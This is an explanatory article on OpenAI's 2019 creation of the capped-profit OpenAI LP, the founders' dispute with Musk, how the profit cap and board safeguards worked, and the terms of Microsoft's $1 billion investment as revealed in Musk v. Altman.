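# OpenAI's 2019 restructuring: the capped-profit OpenAI LP and Microsoft's $1 billion investment

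## Why did OpenAI create a for-profit company in 2019?

OpenAI is the Californian artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded it in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which the company called OpenAI Nonprofit in 2019 and now calls the OpenAI Foundation. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a second entity, OpenAI LP, which employed about 100 people, most of the organization's staff. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the profits. OpenAI Nonprofit controlled the partnership, and the limited partners were investors and employees whose returns could not exceed a fixed limit. Four months after the announcement, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion.

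OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars and could not raise them as a charity. Many emails and private notes from the period are now public because of *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit that Musk filed in August 2024 and lost because he filed too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). These documents mostly support OpenAI's explanation. They also show that the founders had settled on a for-profit company by the summer of 2017, while Musk was still funding OpenAI, and then fell out over who would control it.

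### The founding promise and the Charter

In the post introducing the nonprofit, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It argued that researchers with no financial obligations could concentrate on doing good, and said it would encourage them to publish and would share any patents with the world. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, and the donors had together committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend very little in the first few years. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

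Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI repeated its launch promise about financial return, in the same words, in its tax filings for 2016 and 2017. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman going further in 2017, when he said "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page-long statement of principles. In it OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It would try to build such systems itself, but would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else do so. Four principles follow:

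- Broadly distributed benefits: OpenAI will use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes, is to humanity.
- Long-term safety: OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe and press other developers to adopt it.
- Technical leadership: OpenAI must itself be at the cutting edge of what AI can do, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.
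- Cooperative orientation: OpenAI will work with other institutions and provide public goods, though it expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it publishes.

The best-known passage, the stop-and-assist clause, is in the section on long-term safety. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The clause does not name an outside judge to decide whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is to building AGI.

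In the Charter's first principle, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. Together with the principle of technical leadership, this amounts to an argument for raising capital, on the grounds that a lab can influence how AGI turns out only if it is at the front, and that staying there is expensive. Fundraising was already under way when the Charter appeared, as Altman had shown Microsoft a plan for a new commercial venture a month earlier.

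### The case for more money

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system, had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 for the largest training runs, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's Law for computer chips, would have produced about a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI ran into this trend in 2017, when it was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes updates that Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, sent to Musk and Brockman. In June, Sutskever wrote that engineers had recently learned to use hundreds of processors for one experiment, so a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive. Until then, an academic group could keep up with Google, because Google's extra machines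 only let it run more experiments at once. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

Donations fell far short of that. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, or 13 percent of the $1 billion its donors had announced. Musk gave roughly $38 million of it.

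However, most of the shortfall was still in the future. Sutskever's 5,000 processors would have cost at most $18 million over the following year. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not make the team move faster at that point. In December 2018, less than three months before the restructuring, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years even with aggressive growth, though that forecast may already have counted on the first investors. OpenAI therefore seems to have created the LP more to pay for future systems it expected to be expensive than to avoid running out of money soon. That expectation had some basis, since Brockman's upper bound for 2018 alone was more than donors gave in five years.

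At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether a charity could have raised billions, pointing out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Neither figure helps much to answer the question, because Stanford is an old university with generations of graduates to ask, and $200 billion was Altman's measure of what the nonprofit's stake had become by 2026, not of what OpenAI needed in 2019. Evidence from the time is more useful. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that wealthy people had an appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it. By Brockman's account, Musk himself had warned that donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills". Altman testified that he and Brockman did raise about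 $50 million from charitable donors after Musk stopped his quarterly gifts.

Staff were the other expense. OpenAI was competing for specialists with Google and Amazon, as TechCrunch noted when the partnership was announced, and a charity has no shares to give them. Brockman wrote in a January 2018 email that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. Altman later testified that in the early days he had given employees some of his own equity interests. The partnership gave OpenAI a regular way to grant equity. In the March 2019 announcement, OpenAI (2019) promised "startup-like equity" and said it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people.

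Even after Microsoft's investment, Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably", as Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*. For scale, Vanian cited the charity United Way, which says it raises $4.6 billion a year.

### The founders' dispute

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure before OpenAI existed. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In July 2017 Brockman proposed to Musk that, starting in 2018, OpenAI become a for-profit working on AI research and hardware. Musk replied that he had a tentative game plan.

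In the negotiations over shares and control that followed, Musk wanted a majority stake, the post of chief executive, and the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. PBS reported that he testified at the trial that growth would have diluted his position. Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. Then, on September 20, they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email, they criticized Altman, writing that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

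Musk replied that day that the others could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would provide no more funds until they firmly committed to stay. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Musk through Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, that he too would like to continue with the nonprofit structure.

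In private notes from November 6, however, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission. He added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were running a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

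Musk now favored Tesla as OpenAI's source of funds. In early February 2018 he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called the idea "exactly right". The other founders did not want to work at Tesla. On February 20 Musk resigned from the board but agreed to keep donating and advising, and he helped pay for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. On August 31, 2018 Altman sent him a draft term sheet outlining a deal for OpenAI LP, but Musk did not respond.

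In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers (2026) treated the ultimatum, the assurances, the text of Brockman's notes, the resignation and the term sheet as undisputed facts. The parties still disagree about whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts, whether he relied on the assurances, and whether OpenAI told him enough about its plans.

Musk reads the notes as proof that Altman and Brockman reassured him while secretly planning a for-profit, and he says later messages to him hid the extent of the change. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) argues that by "commit" Musk meant accepting a specific package: two more board seats for him, a promise by Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. It says the two never accepted the package, and that Brockman was explaining to himself why accepting would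 be dishonest. It adds that Musk and his staff knew which structure the two preferred.

OpenAI is right that Musk also wanted a for-profit. His lawyers quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but in the longer call notes he asks how to "transition from non-profit" to a philanthropic company that "is B-corp or C-corp or something". Musk's case is stronger on the assurances. Brockman may have refused the package, but he and Altman had still told Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, and Brockman expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a reader could take Brockman's notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. She was not finding that he had deceived anyone, since at that stage a judge must read the evidence in favor of the side resisting the motion.

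### How Altman became chief executive

Musk and Altman had both wanted the top job at OpenAI. When Musk left, Altman was still president of Y Combinator, a program that funds and advises young companies. On March 8, 2019, Y Combinator announced that he was stepping down to spend more time on AI but would remain its chairman (Somerville, 2019, *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*). Three days later, OpenAI's announcement listed him as chief executive. In a post that May, Altman (2019) described himself as only an adviser to Y Combinator and wrote that he was glad to focus on OpenAI "more fully".

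Accounts differ on whether Altman left Y Combinator voluntarily. *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* (Al-Sibai) cites a Washington Post report that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, dismissed him. Graham denies this. According to Gruber's (2026) summary of Graham's position, Altman could have stayed if he had found someone else to run OpenAI.

By OpenAI's own account, the appointment changed little inside the company at first. Jack Clark, its policy director, told TechCrunch that Sutskever, now chief scientist, and Brockman, the chief technology officer, led research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management".

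Altman took no shares in the new company. In October 2022, while drafting a reply to Musk, he texted Zilis, "I personally have no equity and never have", and he told a Senate committee much the same in 2023. Those statements are accurate only for direct holdings. He confirmed under oath in May 2026 that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Gruber, relying on an unnamed source, puts Y Combinator's stake at about 0.6 percent, worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Altman's share of that stake is not public.

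## How did the capped-profit partnership work?

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP. Another company may have sat between the two, because OpenAI wrote in a tax filing for 2021 that the nonprofit kept control of the partnership "through control of its general partner". Either way, the nonprofit's board ran OpenAI LP. Limited partners do not normally take part in running a partnership, although Microsoft soon obtained approval rights over some major decisions.

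### The duty to the Charter

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI LP's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put a warning about this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. For example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if investors then received nothing.

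According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told investors that it might never make a profit, was "under no obligation" to make one, and could put all of its cash flow back into research. Nearly the same warning appears on the cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a company through which employees held their stakes. The warning's main use is probably legal, because a limited partner who has signed it would find it hard to sue the board for giving up profit in favor of safety.

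The warning allowed directors to put the mission first but did not require them to, and limited partners had little reason to enforce the mission. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, points out that the power to enforce it belongs to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI Nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets.

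The Aestas contract also gives an idea of what "startup-like equity" meant for staff, at least by 2023. Employees earned their units over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. They could not transfer units without the company's consent. Anyone who left and did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days lost all their units, including those already earned.

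### The board and its safeguards

OpenAI adopted two rules to limit the influence of directors' financial interests on its decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of limited partners might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, which OpenAI said included any decision to pay investors or employees.

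The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold stakes. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman worked for OpenAI LP. The non-employee members included Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

Sources disagree about the eighth director. TechCrunch named Sue Yoon on the day of the announcement, but OpenAI's page now lists Shivon Zilis, with a footnote dating the list to March 11, 2019. TechCrunch's same-day report is more likely to be correct. Zilis had certainly joined by 2020, since OpenAI Nonprofit's tax return for that year, as republished by Siviq, lists her as a director. The difference has some bearing on the Musk lawsuit, because if Zilis, who was Musk's liaison, was already a director, someone close to him was on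 the board that oversaw the restructuring.

The safeguards left some room for interpretation. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and Altman has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. OpenAI's announcement did not say whether such holdings counted as stakes. A director could also depend on the partnership for a job without owning any of it. The OpenAI nonprofit reported in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) that four of its eight voting directors were independent. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the board "remains majority independent". He may have been using a different test, since the tax authorities also consider pay and business dealings, and the board's membership had changed by then.

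### What moved and what stayed

When OpenAI announced the move of most of its staff to the for-profit, it did not mention intellectual property. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that OpenAI moved all employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit to the for-profit. She relied on testimony from a witness OpenAI had chosen to speak for it. She also found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the profit cap.

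OpenAI responds that the nonprofit sold these assets at a fair price. It told California's attorney general that the nonprofit received a capped equity stake in return, based on an independent valuation that the board requested. This was in addition to the nonprofit's residual stake, its right to whatever was left after everyone else reached their caps.

The nonprofit kept its governing role, its educational programs (Scholars and Fellows) and its policy initiatives. It had $31.0 million in assets, mostly cash, at the start of 2020 and $21.4 million at the end. Donations fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020. Despite the transfer, the nonprofit reported 11 employees for the year, but several mainly worked elsewhere in OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman each averaged 10 hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for related organizations. The nonprofit's largest expense was a $10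 million grant to UBI Charitable, a charity in Oakland. The nonprofit credited itself with its main research achievement for 2020, the language model GPT-3, "through its control of OpenAI, L.P."

According to the Seattle technology site GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the 2026 trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced. The nonprofit's 2020 return, however, includes the UBI Charitable grant and a full-time policy employee. Still, the nonprofit, which had recently been the whole of OpenAI, was by then spending less than $1 million a year on pay.

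### How the cap divided the money

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each limited partner. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could collect $1 billion before reaching the cap. That would take growth of about 58 percent a year for 10 years, or 26 percent a year for 20.

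Outsiders who knew the multiple still needed to know how much investors had contributed and what employees could earn to work out when the nonprofit would start to receive money. The partnership's total cap became public through the Musk lawsuit. According to *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI set the cap "north of $250 billion" and had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in residual returns.

A simplified model shows what this means. Suppose that OpenAI LP pays out a total of D over its lifetime, and that the first $250 billion goes to holders of capped stakes. The nonprofit's residual is then D minus $250 billion, or zero if D is smaller than that:

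- If OpenAI distributes $100 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing.
- If it distributes $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $250 billion, or half.
- If it distributes $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $750 billion, or three quarters.

For the nonprofit to get 90 percent, OpenAI would have to distribute $2.5 trillion.

The model understates what the nonprofit could receive, because it omits the capped stake that the nonprofit was given for its assets. That stake would presumably have paid out alongside everyone else's, as part of the first $250 billion, and it could be large. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 percent of what limited partners had contributed, according to GeekWire, which leaves less than $180 million from all the others. At 100 times their money, those others could receive about $18 billion, and Microsoft could receive $20 billion. Together that is $38 billion, so more than $200 billion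 of the $250 billion presumably belonged to employees, to the nonprofit, or to investors whom OpenAI expected to bring in later. OpenAI has not published the split.

### Was the cap too high to matter?

OpenAI justified the 100x cap by saying that it was "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and that it expected to lower the multiple in later rounds as the risks fell. If an investor either reaches the cap or loses everything, the investment breaks even on average at a 1 percent chance of success with a 100x cap, 5 percent with a 20x cap, and 10 percent with a 10x cap. People who thought OpenAI was very unlikely to build a profitable AGI therefore had a reason to insist on a high multiple.

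OpenAI also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. Taken literally, with $250 billion owed, this means at least $25 trillion. The cap was meant for a world in which one company earned that much. In a 2020 remark quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, Altman said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" (the light cone is everything that could ever be reached from Earth), and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

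Critics thought the cap would rarely apply. TechCrunch wrote that it was understandable that some people considered the structure "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals. Over 10 years, those caps would still allow annual returns of up to about 26 and 35 percent, respectively.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had a similar reaction while Microsoft was finalizing its investment. In a July 14, 2019, email that GeekWire found among the court filings, she wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing if OpenAI succeeded, and the cap did not apply to that income.

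When Musk testified in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that capped profits would not break the agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk replied that it depended on the height of the cap, and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

Hood was right about ordinary success. OpenAI could have become one of the most profitable companies in the world without paying its nonprofit a dollar of residual profit. The cap still mattered because it would have moved enormous sums to the nonprofit if OpenAI had earned trillions, but it protected the public only in that case. A lower cap would have extended that protection to smaller successes, and the Microsoft deal suggests that OpenAI could have set one. Four months after the announcement, Microsoft accepted a 20x cap, although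 it also received cloud business and a license that ordinary investors did not get.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI lowered the multiple in later rounds, as it had said it would. The table shows the terms of Microsoft's three main investments, as given in *Musk v. Altman*. The last column shows the yearly growth needed to reach the cap in 10 years.

| Agreed | Investment | Cap on returns | Multiple | Growth per year |
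|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20x | 35% |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6x | 20% |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6x at first | 20%, before increases |

The three caps add up to $92 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the same figure for the return on $13 billion in a January 2023 memo to the company's board, so it seems to have been the most that Microsoft could receive at the time.

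The 2023 deal weakened the cap considerably by raising it 20 percent a year. After four increases, a $60 billion cap becomes $124 billion, and after ten, about $370 billion. An investment that grows by less than 20 percent a year would never catch up with the cap. In May 2023, four months after agreeing to these terms, Altman listed the profit caps among OpenAI's safeguards in his Senate testimony and said that "binding legal commitments" enforced them. The parties could still renegotiate those commitments, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

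Two years later OpenAI decided to drop the caps. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many AGI companies. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them traditional, easily understood equity, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure.

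Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argues that Altman's explanation does not make much sense. If competition had made trillion-dollar profits unlikely, the caps would rarely apply and investors would have no reason to object to them. Investors wanted the caps removed, which suggests they still saw a real chance of exceeding them. Complexity may also have put off some investors, as OpenAI said, but a company can simplify its shares and still limit what they pay.

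By 2025 the cap was also no longer a remote limit for the earliest investors. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* calculated that anyone who had invested when OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less would have made 100 times their money at its new valuation of $300 billion. The commenter concluded that 100x had always been too low, whereas critics in 2019 had said it was too high. The $3 billion figure is an assumption, and the calculation ignores dilution from new shares. The cap also applied to money paid out rather than to valuation. Even so, a cap can hold down the price of a stake long before the company distributes any profit, because nobody would pay more for a stake than they expected it to return.

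OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. All owners now hold the same type of stock, with no limit on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

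With this change, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the investors' caps in exchange for a share of whatever OpenAI distributes. In the simplified model, a 26 percent stake brings it $26 billion if OpenAI distributes $100 billion, when it would have received nothing under the old arrangement. If OpenAI distributes $1 trillion, the nonprofit receives $260 billion instead of $750 billion. The two arrangements pay the same when OpenAI distributes about $338 billion. Adding Microsoft's caps from 2021 and 2023 to the original $250 billion would raise that point to about $435 billion, and the caps' yearly increases would raise it further. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant would return some of what the Foundation gave up at the high end, but OpenAI has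 described the additional equity only as "significant".

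## What did Microsoft and OpenAI get from the $1 billion deal?

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP. OpenAI gained the money to train much larger systems and a partner to build supercomputers for them. Microsoft gained a prominent customer for Azure, its cloud computing business, and a first claim on selling OpenAI's technology. Court documents later showed that Microsoft could also block some of OpenAI LP's most important decisions.

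### What the companies announced

OpenAI (2019) said in a post by Brockman that the two companies would develop a hardware and software platform within Azure "which will scale to AGI". They would also design new supercomputing technology together, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) said OpenAI would move its services to Azure, but Nellis (2019) reported in *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI* that it would move many of them, not all. The money went to OpenAI LP, but OpenAI told Bloomberg that the partnership covered the whole organization, including the nonprofit (Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*). Bass called the deal "an about-face of sorts" because some AI researchers had seen OpenAI as a counterweight to large technology companies.

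Microsoft also became OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing what Brockman called "pre-AGI technologies". He wrote that the most obvious way for OpenAI to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Tesla, had similarly argued in the "cash cow" email that Musk forwarded in early 2018 that building a product from scratch "would steal focus" from research and take a long time (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). Under a license, Microsoft could design, sell and support the products while OpenAI continued its research.

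Licensing still left OpenAI under commercial pressure, since a partner will only pay for technology it can sell. *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) reports that in the months after the deal, Altman began to stress the need to commercialize in internal messages. By February 2023, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT subscriptions directly to the public.

### How Microsoft paid

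Both companies refused to tell Reuters whether the investment was cash or Azure credits. Brockman told TechCrunch that day that it was "a cash investment into OpenAI LP" with a standard capital commitment structure, in which the investor promises a total and the company requests parts of it as needed. OpenAI planned to spend the money in less than five years, "and possibly much sooner". TechCrunch also cited a New York Times report that Microsoft could pay in installments over as long as a decade. Both accounts could be correct if Microsoft had up to ten years to pay but OpenAI planned to use the money in less than five.

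Either timetable meant a huge increase in spending. Nellis found in OpenAI's tax filings that it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in the 2017 tax year, about a quarter of its expenses. Spending $1 billion over five years would average $200 million a year.

Later reports at least partly contradict Brockman's description. The 2020 article on GPT-3 described the $1 billion as split between cash and Azure credits. The Information, which had seen internal data, reported that the deal "included a lot of Azure credits" and that OpenAI had therefore barely generated revenue for Microsoft as an Azure customer. Brockman could still have been right if Microsoft gave the credits on top of its investment. Neither company has published the split.

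The split between cash and credits matters because credits cost Microsoft less than their face value. Under a 2016 contract, OpenAI paid $10 million for Azure services with a list price of $60 million, and Microsoft projected a loss of $15 million, according to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. This implies Microsoft expected to spend about $25 million providing the services, or 42 cents per dollar of list price. If half of the $1 billion had been credits at the same ratio, the whole investment would have cost Microsoft about $710 million. Microsoft was also likely to get some of the cash back, since OpenAI had agreed to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft.

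### What the contracts added

The detailed terms became public through *Musk v. Altman*. According to the lawsuit, Microsoft received a convertible limited partnership interest (a stake it could later exchange for another kind), with profits capped at $20 billion. GeekWire reports that the deal also included an option for a second $1 billion.

Microsoft signed a separate Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement with OpenAI LP and the nonprofit. It promised to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and the two OpenAI entities agreed to use Microsoft as their only cloud supplier. Microsoft also received an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one OpenAI model, which OpenAI could not make open source during that year.

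The public announcement had called Microsoft only a "preferred" partner, so outsiders did not know that it had exclusive rights to any model. OpenAI had promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish, but its charity signed a contract that forbade releasing a model, though the restriction covered only one model for one year. Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3 in 2020, and its rights grew with the investments of 2021 and 2023. Nadella testified that OpenAI kept the right to commercialize its own technology despite Microsoft's exclusive license.

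The initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, as Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported from the trial. This was the deal's most important limit for OpenAI's mission because it kept AGI itself with OpenAI while letting Microsoft make money from the systems leading up to it.

How well the limit worked depended on who declared that AGI had arrived and which definition they used. In the July 2019 post, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The Charter's definition was based on economically valuable work instead, so a system could plausibly meet one definition but not the other.

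Willison (2026) traces later changes to the AGI clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. By 2023 the companies had reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, Microsoft would lose access only once OpenAI could pay it in full. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could declare AGI by itself; after that, an independent panel had to verify the declaration. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

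### The power to block

An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, described Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to OpenAI LP's structure, payments to partners, dissolution, and any merger, even one meant to honor the stop-and-assist clause. These decisions needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed about 85 percent, so it could block any of them. The other limited partners would have had to put in roughly $820 million more to outvote it, and Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021.

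Piedmont Exedra, reporting on the trial, described Microsoft's right more narrowly, as a right to participate in major decisions that affected its commercialization of the technology. The 2019 memo is probably the better guide to the original right, because OpenAI wrote it while the companies were making the deal.

This kind of veto let Microsoft block a merger, but not order one, choose OpenAI's research projects or replace its chief executive. Those powers stayed with the nonprofit's board, on which Microsoft had no seat. The board did not consult Microsoft before firing Altman in November 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, warned Nadella only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft then had considerable influence over Altman's return, mainly because of its money, its computers and its offer to hire OpenAI's staff, which it could have made without any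 approval rights.

The veto became more valuable in 2025, when OpenAI needed to replace the capped-profit company to secure a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the restructuring. OpenAI therefore had to negotiate with Microsoft, which received a stake that OpenAI valued at about $135 billion, rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. It is hard to say how much of this Microsoft owed to the veto, because it had invested over $13 billion and would have had a strong claim to a large stake anyway.

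### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Two years before investing $1 billion, Microsoft turned down a much smaller request from OpenAI. In August 2017, after an OpenAI program beat a professional player at Dota 2, Altman asked Nadella for computing worth about $300 million at list prices to try the full five-on-five game. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, estimated that this would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, "which frankly makes it a non-starter". He wrote that the arrangement would make financial sense only if it directly produced more than $500 million in additional revenue, as Warren (2026) reports in *Microsoft was worried OpenAI would run off to Amazon and 'shit-talk' Azure*.

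Altman then made a cheaper proposal. OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox division and share its technology and intellectual property in exchange for more support, which Microsoft's executives estimated at $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits. The Xbox team was interested but would not cover the cost. Microsoft passed up access to OpenAI's technology for at most a twentieth of what it agreed to invest in 2019, though OpenAI was then best known for AI that played games.

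In January 2018 Microsoft's executives debated whether to keep supporting OpenAI. Nadella could not tell what research it was doing or how that might help Microsoft, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). He complained that Microsoft was "just renting/discounting" hardware and learning nothing in return. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (graphics processors), and doubted that an AGI breakthrough was near. But they worried about Amazon, OpenAI's previous cloud supplier. Scott feared that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then produce a big innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitors.

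The 2019 contracts dealt with most of these complaints. The joint development agreement let Microsoft learn from OpenAI's work, exclusivity kept OpenAI from moving to Amazon, and the partnership interest gave Microsoft a chance to earn back what it spent.

Scott saw a possible problem with the new structure before it existed. When Altman's plan for a commercial venture reached Microsoft in March 2018, Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". At least two important backers knew that a for-profit was under discussion. Musk had negotiated over one in 2017. In September 2017, Zilis told Musk that, by Altman's account, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. In April 2019,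 Altman texted Musk asking to talk about Microsoft's investment. Nadella testified that Musk never contacted him to object. Scott's email shows that Microsoft saw the risk of a dispute with donors, but it does not show that Microsoft knew OpenAI had broken a promise to any of them. In the 2019 agreements, OpenAI assured Microsoft that the deal breached no obligation to a third party.

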